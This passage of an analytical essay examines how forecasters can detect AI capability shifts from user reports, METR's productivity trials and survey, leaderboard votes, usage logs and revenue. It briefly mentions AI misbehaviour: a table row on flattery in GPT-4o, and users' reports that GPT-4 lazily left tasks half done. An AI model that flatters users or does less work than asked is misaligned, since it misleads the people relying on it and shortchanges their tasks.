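| Step-by-step prompting | 17 July 2020 | 2021 (scratchpads); January 2022 (chain of thought) | 2022 |
| Better coding agents | December 2025 | 19 December 2025 (METR) | January 2026 |
| AI finding real software flaws | September 2025 (curl); March 2026 (Linux) | November 2024 (Big Sleep) | March to April 2026 |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | By 27 April 2025 | None before release | 27 April 2025 |
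| Faults in Claude | August 2025 | None that caught the faults early | September 2025 |

Users were clearly the first to notice step-by-step prompting and the two drops in quality. Users and researchers nearly tied on coding agents, and researchers were well ahead on software flaws.

### Shifts that researchers showed first

Users can't notice what a system can do before they have access to it. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Biologists outside the company couldn't run the system until July 2021, after the contest had settled the main question of whether it could predict protein shapes accurately.

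OpenAI noticed some of GPT-3's abilities before users did, but not all of them. Before outsiders had access to the model, OpenAI's paper showed that it could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Matuschak (2023), in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, quotes a news report on a talk by Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research. According to the report, OpenAI found during training that GPT-3 could unexpectedly speak Italian and write Python, but learned from a user's tweet after release that it could also build websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that some abilities are discovered only when a huge number of people use a model, and worried that a company could build a model that was good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

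Researchers are also usually the first to show an ability's limits. AI Dungeon users could not have established that step-by-step prompting fails in small models, however many successful dialogues they had.

### Changes that users announced and nobody confirmed

In the summer of 2023 many users said that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. OpenAI's Peter Welinder denied it on 13 July and suggested that people who use a model heavily start noticing faults they had missed. A few days later, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove the users right. It reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

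Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so neither was checking. The model's behaviour had changed, which can be a nuisance for anyone relying on it, but the test didn't show that it had lost an ability. In this case, researchers added a mistaken report of lost ability to the users' claim.

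In December 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy and was leaving tasks half done. OpenAI replied that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November. Some users guessed that GPT-4 had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. Rob Lynch, a developer, found that it gave shorter answers when the prompt included a December date, but Ian Arawjo, a researcher, couldn't reproduce the result, and nobody has confirmed the explanation. In January 2024 OpenAI released a new version that it said was meant to reduce laziness, so the users' complaint was probably at least partly right.

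### How hindsight selects the hits

People who write about early users usually start from a change that proved to be real and look for the first person who mentioned it. Suppose that users claim 200 new abilities in a month and 10 of the claims are right. A historian who starts from the 10 real abilities will find that an early user reported each one, but a forecaster who picked a claim at random that month would have had only a 5% chance of picking a true one.

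KaryoKleptid's posts are famous among people who study prompting because step-by-step reasoning later became standard. Nobody seems to have counted the other claims about GPT-3 from that July, so the false alarm rate of its early users is unknown. The cases in the table have the same weakness, since they show that users can notice a change first but not how often users who announce one are right.

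Selection also happens within a single post. AI Dungeon let players undo a bad reply with one click, and the transcript they shared kept no trace of it. If a model gets a problem right 10% of the time by luck, a player who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one success to post. A reader of Robertson's post predicted in 2020 that the most widely shared examples would be those in which it was hardest to tell how much of the work the human had done.

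The remedy is to record claims when people make them and check all of them later. Kroah-Hartman comes closer to this than most users, because he said publicly for months that the reports were bad before he said they were good. Karpathy also put his doubts on record in October. But both are famous partly because they changed their minds at the right time, and it is easier to forget sceptics who did so too early.

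Reports written in hindsight can also get dates wrong. Willison's post of 4 January placed both new models in November, but GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. An error of a few weeks is large enough to reverse the order of METR's result and the first reports about coding agents.

### A new use or a new ability

When users report that AI can do something new, either the model has changed or someone has found a better way to use an existing one. GPT-3 did not change between May and July 2020, but by July AI Dungeon players had discovered step-by-step prompting, which OpenAI's tests had missed.

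Such discoveries were common with GPT-3. Gwern notes that the model scored below chance on one test of word meanings in OpenAI's paper, but over 70% with better prompts. Reynolds and McDonell raised a smaller version of GPT-3 from 18.7 to 33.3 on a standard 100-point scale for translations by changing only the layout of a request to translate French. Gwern's rule is that prompting can prove that a model has some knowledge but not that it lacks it, since another prompt might have worked.

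A new ability in a new model is evidence about the pace of progress. But if users have found a new use for an ability the old model already had, then earlier tests underestimated that model, and forecasters should raise their estimate of it too. Otherwise, progress will seem to have suddenly accelerated.

Testing the old model with the new prompts and tools, and the new model with the old ones, would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts and tools. Willison did part of this by accident when he went back to Sonnet 4.5 with the same tools on the same project, and he noticed no difference on that work.

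## Experiments on whether users judge AI correctly

Willison's return to Sonnet 4.5 was an unplanned test with one person and one project, and the work wasn't timed. To learn how reliable such impressions are, experimenters have to ask people how much AI helps them and measure how much it helps on the same work. In May 2026, METR knew of only one study that had done both. Its participants thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

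### What programmers believed in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that job. Because they listed the jobs before the coin flip, using AI couldn't inflate the results by leading them to split one job into several.

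The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Source | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Programmers, before the work | 24% less |
| Programmers, after the work | 20% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
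| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the extra time runs from 2% to 39%. The raw times were 34% longer with AI, but the AI group had happened to get slightly harder jobs in the coin flips, and METR corrected for that. The programmers had logged the times themselves, but still believed at the end that AI had made them faster.

The experts' estimates were less accurate than the programmers', even though the experts knew the trial's design and METR paid them for accuracy. This trial therefore gives no reason to prefer researchers' opinions to users'.

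The programmers estimated reasonably well in general. Their forecasts of how long each job would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to see because a programmer does each job only once, with or without AI, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Even with careful records, one programmer couldn't have learned much about that difference. All 246 jobs together gave an interval 37 percentage points wide, and one programmer's share, about 15 jobs, would give an interval running from roughly a third less time to more than twice as much.

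Chance can't explain the whole error, though. Random errors by 16 people would have partly cancelled out, but the average guess was still off by about 40 points. Screen recordings suggest that programmers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant admitted to often looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished, though much less during the trial. People may not count such minutes as time spent on the job.

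The 19% slowdown applies only to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their large projects very well. Becker and colleagues thought AI might considerably speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The finding that users misjudge AI's effect on their speed is more likely to last, since users of newer models also can't see how long the same work would have taken without AI. But users will notice a large enough effect without a trial, such as finishing a 20-hour job in two hours.

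Later work broadly supports the finding. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, found that results based on perception were more positive than objective, statistically tested ones. But users can judge some things well. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used coding agents understood their code less well than people who used chatbots, and users' ratings of their own understanding matched their test results fairly well. People can check their understanding by looking at the code, but they can't check time saved that way.

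### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data had become unreliable. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges are consistent with AI having no effect.

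The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, which removed those who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any job that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a programmer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 15% of the total time. If the programmer keeps those three jobs out of the trial, the trial will measure no saving. Some programmers submitted jobs but didn't finish them when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of the jobs that had to be done without it. Some also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a job had taken.

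METR (2026) concluded that AI probably helped more than the figures showed, but that the figures were only very weak evidence of how much more. TFD (2026) tried a rough correction in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI saved about 6% of the time across the whole sample, and 12% on jobs that programmers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half the data was missing and that the missing jobs resembled those in the sample where AI saved the most time, which raised the estimate to about 20%. That assumption was deliberately generous, but the estimate may still be too low if the missing jobs were mostly ones that AI cuts from 20 hours to two.

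The refusals are a signal from users that AI had become more valuable to them, but they don't show that it had made them faster. They are more convincing than praise because people gave up paid work to keep their tools, and they appeared before METR had a usable estimate of the speed-up. But METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour between the trials, so some people may have declined because of the money. Programmers may also like AI for reasons other than speed. Some in the first trial said it made work take less effort, and many kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down.

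### Faster work and more valuable work

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable AI made their work, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times.

Both answers can be right. Speed uplift is the factor by which AI reduces the time a set of tasks takes, while value uplift is the factor by which it raises the worth of what a person produces. METR (2026) illustrates the difference with an engineer who spends eight hours a day writing documents and code changes. Without AI, each document or code change takes an hour, and the engineer writes four of each. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight code changes.

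The old workload of four documents and four code changes would now take six hours instead of eight, a speed uplift of 1.33. The new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI and now takes eight, an uplift of 1.5. METR assumes that value equals the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so value rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 1.41.

The next table shows what happens as AI gets better at code. The first two rows are METR's own cases, and the third uses the same formula.

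| Speed of AI on code | Speed uplift, old tasks | Value uplift | Speed uplift, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.50 |

Value uplift falls between the two measures of speed, provided people know how much time AI saves them and choose their tasks sensibly. People asked how much faster AI makes them will probably think of the tasks they do now, and so give the highest of the three figures. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured on current tasks, the academic is 3.9 times as fast that week, even if the website hardly matters to the research.

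The survey's sample may be unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who finish a long survey about AI may have unusual views on it. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two measures of value. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR suspects that its own staff gave the lowest estimates because knowing about the first trial made them more accurate, but they may have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. Nobody timed their work, so the survey can't show which explanation is right.

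### What one person can tell about a new model

People trying a new model usually know which one it is and have often read what others think of it, which can influence their judgment. Blind comparisons remove that influence. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website, later renamed LMArena, where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer.

The site turns these votes into ratings on a scale like the Elo system in chess. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, who studied a similar site run by the French government, explain that a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning. For a gap of d points, the better model's chance of winning a vote is

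P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When two models' ratings differ by 50 points, the better model wins 57% of the time and the worse one still wins 43%. With 100 votes, the typical chance error in the winner's share is 5 percentage points, and a standard test would detect the gap about three times in ten. With 400 votes, the error falls to 2.5 percentage points, and the test would detect the gap about four times in five. A formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 52% to 62% for a 57% share of 400 votes.

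Suppose one person compares an old and a new model on 20 prompts without knowing which is which, and the new one is 50 points better. They will prefer the new model on most of the prompts about two times in three, and the old one about one time in five. If the models were equally good, they would still prefer the new one on most prompts 41% of the time. A favourable impression is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely after a 50-point improvement as after none. It is even weaker evidence of improvement when the user knows which model is new.

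Larger gaps are much easier to see. With a 200-point gap, the better model wins 76% of the time, and about 30 comparisons are enough to detect the difference. If a single user has a job with a clear right answer, and the old model failed at it 20 times while the new one succeeds five times in a row, the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. One person's general impression that a new model is "smarter" is weak evidence, but their report that it now does a particular job can be strong evidence about that job.

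The calculation optimistically treats every vote as equally informative. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared answers that researchers had deliberately made better or worse, and picked the better one 66.9% of the time. About two-thirds of their advantage over guessing was linked to the answers' length. Length was a useful clue because the better answers tended to be longer, but a model can produce long answers that aren't good. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that different groups of raters can disagree widely about single answers and still produce the same overall ranking. A stable leaderboard is therefore not a good reason to trust one person's vote.

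### How public leaderboards mislead

Collecting enough votes removes random errors but not errors that voters share. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed about 137,000 French votes and found that answers with more bold text and a more varied vocabulary won more often. When they adjusted for presentation, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places in the ranking. The adjusted ranking agreed with outside benchmarks no better than the original, so the adjustment may also have removed some real differences in quality. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) adds that these leaderboards reward apparent helpfulness more than factual correctness, and that people can manipulate the votes.

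Companies can also choose which scores the public sees. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one, so this raises a company's published score even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate the problem, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.)

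Companies whose models appeared more often also got more user prompts that they could train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test that resembles the arena, but helped little on other tasks. A score can therefore rise because a company has learned what voters like.

Very few votes may separate the top models on Chatbot Arena. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two well-chosen votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first. A new leader is therefore weak evidence of a capability shift unless it leads by a wide margin.

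### Wrong about the level, right about the trend

A constant bias makes each year's answer wrong, but a forecaster can still notice a shift, because dividing one year's answer by the previous year's cancels out the bias and gives the right trend.

A rough comparison of METR's survey and trials suggests that people overestimated the uplift from AI in both 2025 and 2026 but got the trend about right. The median survey respondent put the value uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, about 1.5 times as high. In the first trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, a speed uplift of 0.84. In the second trial, returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, a speed uplift of 1.22, which is also about 1.5 times as high.

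That match could easily be a coincidence. The second trial's interval is very wide, and its estimate is probably too low. The survey also covered different people and asked about value rather than speed. Respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later, when they knew that models had improved. The survey would have given the same answers if the true value uplift had stayed at 1 and people had gone from overrating AI by a factor of 1.3 to overrating it by a factor of 2.

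The bias will probably grow. In METR's example, when AI goes from making coding twice as fast to making it ten times as fast, value uplift rises from 1.41 to 3.16, but speed uplift on new tasks rises from 1.5 to 5.5. People who report speed will therefore increasingly exaggerate the growth in value as AI improves, and this may also affect surveys of Anthropic's staff. Leaderboard scores will also drift upwards if companies keep getting better at pleasing voters.

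Self-reported gains from AI can also fall while AI improves. In the software company Atlassian's 2024 annual survey of programmers and their managers, most programmers had yet to see real gains from AI. A year later, Atlassian (2025) reported that 68% were saving more than ten hours a week. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that by 2026 the share saving at least ten hours had fallen to 26%. Coding agents had improved greatly in the meantime, as programmers noticed that winter, but anyone using these surveys to track capability would have concluded that AI had got worse. Perhaps people had begun to compare AI with last year's AI instead of with no AI, or perhaps they were spending more time correcting its output.

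METR's newest study design directly measures the change from one model to the next. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight working hours to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. The design doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI, but forecasters don't need that number to detect shifts. The pilot covered only one task, and METR published it on 30 November, nearly six months after Fable 5 came out.

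## Usage logs, spending and adoption statistics

AI companies can see what customers do with a new model as soon as it goes on sale, so they could notice a capability shift months before an experiment like METR's produces a result. Outsiders have to wait for the companies to publish data or look for evidence elsewhere, such as in payments and public code. These data show what people do with AI rather than what they think of it, so they avoid the misjudgements that METR found among programmers. But people also change how they use AI for reasons unrelated to its capabilities.

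The table lists the main data series, starting with those that register changes and are published fastest. OpenRouter passes programmers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. GitHub hosts much of the world's open-source code, and Ramp issues payment cards to businesses.

| What the series counts | Who holds it | Wait before outsiders can see it | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
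| Text sent to each model | OpenRouter | Days | Free offers, price, a few large accounts |
| Public code changes signed by an agent | Anyone who counts them on GitHub | Days | Whether users keep the signature, how finely they divide their work |
| What people use a model for, and how | Anthropic, OpenAI | Six weeks to several months | Seasons, product design, newcomers |
| Revenue | AI companies | Weeks to months, less after a leak | Price, computing capacity, competition |
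| Firms that use or pay for AI | US Census Bureau, Ramp | Weeks, but the figures move slowly | Budgets, choice of sample, wording |
| Software releases and jobs | Researchers and data firms | Months to years | Almost everything else in the business |

### Which models people choose, and which they keep

Programmers on OpenRouter can switch models easily. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, an analysis of AI adoption up to mid-2025, found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter moved to the newest one within two months. These paying users switched fairly quickly, though many probably took the newest version without comparing it to the old one. Google's customers were less eager to switch, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model, was still the most used Gemini model after several 2.5 models had come out.

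The total amount of use is harder to interpret. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure text. Programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by November, before the winter change in coding agents. But programming prompts were three to four times as long as others. If programming requests used 3.5 times as many tokens as others, they could make up half of all tokens but only 22% of requests. A single large account caused a spike in tool use in May 2025, and when xAI made its models free that autumn, the mix of uses changed within weeks. Price seems to matter less. Across models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, although this comparison doesn't show what happens when a single model gets cheaper.

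Retention, the share of users who come back, may be a better sign of a capability shift. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model, then counted how many used it in later months. Most people soon left. But about 40% of those who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month, far more than among people who started later. (Aubakirova (2025), in *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect*, puts the Gemini figure at almost 35%.)

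The proposed explanation is that some users have a valuable task that no model can yet do, and they try each new model on it. When a model succeeds, they build their systems around it and keep using it. People who start using that model later either have no such task or have already found another model for it.

Suppose 1,000 people have been waiting for AI that can do a certain job, and a new model does it well enough for 400 of them. Only those 400 stay. The next month, 1,000 curious people try the same model and 50 stay. Retention is 40% in the first group and 5% in the second. If the model had been no better than its rivals, about 5% of each group would have stayed. A gap between the groups therefore suggests that the model has crossed a threshold, whereas a model can attract huge numbers of users without producing such a gap. The people who were waiting are lead users, and they can be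 identified this way without a survey.

Enthusiasm for AI does not seem to explain why some models' first users stay longer than later ones. Claude Sonnet 4's May group may have been keener on AI, since the model came out on 22 May and everyone in the group had tried it within ten days. But Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash must have had keen first users too, and no group of their users stayed much longer than the others. Habit is a weaker explanation, because it can account for people staying with a model but not for only some models acquiring such users.

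The link between retention and capability is still a guess. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest what the breakthroughs might have been, such as more reliable tool use, but they don't check whether the models that kept their first users had also improved most on tests. Google had offered previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro since March 2025, so the June group may reflect the product's full release more than a new ability. Retention is also slow to measure. The May group reached its fifth month in October, and the report came out in December. OpenRouter could publish first-month figures much sooner, but they might not highlight the same models.

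### What Anthropic's logs caught and missed

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Claude for. To protect privacy, Claude sorts the conversations into categories and no employee reads them. Until mid-2026 each report drew on a seven-day sample, which made the winter change in coding agents hard to notice. The 15 January report (Anthropic, 2026) covered use in November, just before Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The 24 March report (Anthropic, 2026) covered 5 to 12 February and was the first to include Opus 4.5. It appeared 120 days after the model's release, whereas METR's test result took 25 days. No sample covered December or most of January, when many programmers were changing how they worked.

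In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) switched to sampling conversations every day, which lets researchers compare the weeks before and after a release. The daily figures also vary for reasons unrelated to AI. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before American tax returns were due, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

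Product design also affects usage logs. Anthropic rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and finds higher ratings in Claude Code, its coding agent, than in ordinary chat, even when the same model does the work. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of conversation in chat but a single prompt in Claude Code. If many users move from chat to the agent, the logs will show AI working more independently even if no model has improved.

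Anthropic also linked the logs to a survey of about 9,700 users, who reported that AI could do a larger share of their work than the logs showed Claude doing in their occupations. This is partly because nobody does every task in an occupation, and because the survey reached people who use AI a lot. Users who handed over whole tasks most often also thought AI could do the most. They may have learned this by watching it succeed, or they may have delegated because they already believed it. If they learned it by delegating, people who only ask AI for advice could miss abilities that these users have found.

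Daily sampling helps outsiders only if Anthropic publishes the results. In mid-November, Anthropic's public dashboard still dated from 26 June.

### How long agents work unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to a usage-based version of METR's time horizon. It measures how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period, so Anthropic looked at the 99.9th percentile. This rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

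The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it harder work. In support of this, the study found that new users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. A user's trust can therefore keep growing for months after the model stops changing.

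The smooth curve is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September and Opus 4.5 on 24 November, eight weeks later. If customers take up to two months to move to a new model, as they did on OpenRouter, a sudden improvement will appear in the logs as a gradual rise, and the rises from these two releases will merge into one. Claude Code's users may switch faster, which would make Anthropic's argument stronger.

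After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, but nobody took this as a sign that Claude had got worse. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Suppose the new users produced as many turns as the existing users, but no very long ones. The longest 0.1% of all turns would then be the longest 0.2% of the existing users' turns, so the measured duration would fall even if existing users worked as before. The newsletter Latent Space interpreted the chart as showing a recovery when Opus 4.6 came out in February, but the new users were also gaining experience by then.

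Anthropic contrasts these durations with METR's result for Opus 4.5, a time horizon of nearly five hours, and concludes that users give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. As Anthropic acknowledges, METR counts the time a human would need. An agent working five times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in an hour, not far above the longest turns in Claude Code. But those turns are one in a thousand, and most people were far below the limit.

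The series had been rising since October, before Opus 4.5 was released and before programmers publicly reported a threshold. But the rise was steady, so it doesn't show which month the winter change happened, and outsiders first saw the data on 18 February.

### A widening gap between firms

OpenAI publishes similar reports on its business customers. *Enterprise signals* ranks firms each month by output tokens per active user, a measure of how much text OpenAI's models produce for them. In June 2026 the top tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January. Both groups had access to the same models.

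Agents are probably the main reason. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accounted for 64% of the combined output tokens of Codex and ChatGPT by June, and an agent on a long task produces far more text than a chatbot answering a question. A firm can move into the top tenth by switching to agents, whether or not its staff get more done. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of value. The top tenth also contains different firms each month, so the figures don't show that the same companies keep increasing their lead.

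Even so, watching only typical firms would have hidden the change. Their use per person grew by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 over the past year, depending on the industry, which looks like ordinary growth, but the heaviest users were already working in a different way. If typical firms later do the same, usage among the top tenth will have shown the change in adoption months early. It is a weaker early sign of capability shifts, because the models these firms used were already on sale.

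Codex also spread beyond programmers. Between February and June, weekly users grew 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in sales and fivefold in engineering. A department that started with few users can grow by a large multiple and still have far fewer users than engineering. For example, if 50 lawyers and 50,000 engineers had used Codex in February, 5,400 lawyers and 250,000 engineers would have used it in June. OpenAI says programmers adopted it first because code gives agents clear context and tests make the work easier to check.

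Comparing editions is risky. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* earlier reported a gap of 3.5 times, up from 2 times in April 2025, but it defined leading firms as those at the 95th percentile. Differences between its figures and the later ones could therefore reflect the changed definition as well as changes in behaviour.

### Revenue moved after the winter change

Todd likes revenue as a measure because it is hard to game. Customers who pay more for AI are probably getting something more useful from it. His *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026.

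Much of that apparent acceleration could come from the mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times. Suppose OpenAI starts with 80% of the total and grows 3.5 times a year, while Anthropic starts with 20% and grows tenfold. The total grows 4.8 times in the first year and 6.2 times in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd thought it was too early to tell whether Anthropic would keep its pace once it became the larger of the two.

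Anthropic's own figures are more useful for dating the change, because so much of its business is coding. They are mostly run rates, or recent monthly revenue multiplied by 12. Willison (2026) collected those that Anthropic announced up to May. The starting figure comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, and the last two from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The growth rates are approximate, and are calculated from the middle of the month where the exact date is unknown.

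| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Growth per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $4 billion | |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 16% |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | 37% |
| 6 April 2026 | $30 billion | 55% |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | About 40% |
| August 2026 | $65 billion | About 11% |
| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | 9% |

Anthropic's revenue was not an early sign of the shift. It grew 16% a month in the second half of 2025, slower than the company's usual tenfold a year, or 21% a month. At that 16% pace, the run rate would have been $11 billion on 12 February. The actual figure was $14 billion, which hinted at a change but could have come from a single good month. The change was unmistakable by 6 April, when the company announced more than twice the $14 billion that the old pace would have produced. By then, METR's result for Opus 4.5 was 108 days old and Karpathy's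 post about a threshold was more than two months old.

Revenue confirmed that the programmers were reporting something substantial. Many people may post about a new tool because others are doing so, but far fewer will keep paying for one that doesn't help. The $47 billion run rate that Anthropic announced in May also fits the revenue it received, since second-quarter revenue of $11.5 billion equals $46 billion a year. Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion but warned that the two companies may calculate the figure differently.

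Revenue can be a badly misleading measure of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew 45% in the third (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). The third quarter was also the first full quarter in which the public could buy Fable 5, a much stronger model than anything on sale in the spring. A forecaster who used revenue growth to track capability would have concluded that progress had slowed in the quarter when customers got their largest upgrade of the year.

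A shortage of computing capacity is one likely cause. Todd had predicted in the spring that such growth couldn't last because there weren't enough chips to serve the demand. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases by the end of October, nearly all of it tied to computing. A company short of chips may be unable to serve more customers even if its model has improved and they want to use it.

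Until now outsiders have learned these figures from funding announcements and leaks, timed to suit whoever released them. On 26 October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document an American company needs to sell shares to the public. Once its shares are trading, it will have to report every quarter. Those reports will be less frequent than the spring's announcements but much harder to time for effect.

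### Code that agents sign

Claude Code normally adds its name to its commits, so anyone can count the labeled commits in public projects. In February 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of commits on GitHub at about 4%. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

Both figures are consistent with a change that winter, but neither shows when it happened. One is a single measurement, and the other starts at about the time of the change, so it can't show whether the share was already rising. A daily count going back to mid-2025 would settle the question. It would also be unusually independent, since no AI company would control when it came out.

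The count misses commits from which users have removed the signature, as well as a good deal of commercial code, which is private. A commit can be a corrected typo or a whole new feature, so an agent that commits more often will appear to do more work. The level of the share therefore means little by itself, though forecasters would have reason to investigate a sudden jump.

### Surveys of firms, and who is in them

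The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of firms every two weeks for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has included questions about AI since 2023. In the summer of 2025, just under 10% of firms said they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. At about the same time, Epoch AI used Ramp's payment data to estimate that nearly 40% of American businesses were paying for AI products.

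Much of that fourfold gap comes from who is counted. Ramp's customers lean towards technology and finance. Epoch AI reweighted them to match the economy's mix of industries but remained wary, because firms that use Ramp may adopt new products early whatever their industry. The two sources also measure different things. A company where one employee has a chatbot subscription counts as a customer in payment data, but the manager who fills in a government form may not think of that as using AI in production.

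Ramp's skew would make its adoption rate wrong for businesses overall, but could make its trend more useful for forecasting. If its customers adopt AI a year or two before other businesses, their payments today give a rough forecast of the later Census figure. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to Ramp's data and projected adoption by about 80% of businesses by 2028, which it called a naive extrapolation.

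Individuals adopted ChatGPT much faster than earlier household technologies. In just under two years, 10% of Americans were using it weekly, and about six months later 30% were. Epoch AI estimated from the earlier technologies that reaching 10% would take about eight years. But in April 2025 only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it, and most of the others used models well below the best available. Since January 2024 the number of users had grown 4.5 times and the number who paid 3.3 times, so a growing share of users had little contact with the strongest models. An improvement in those models could easily have left most users' behavior unchanged.

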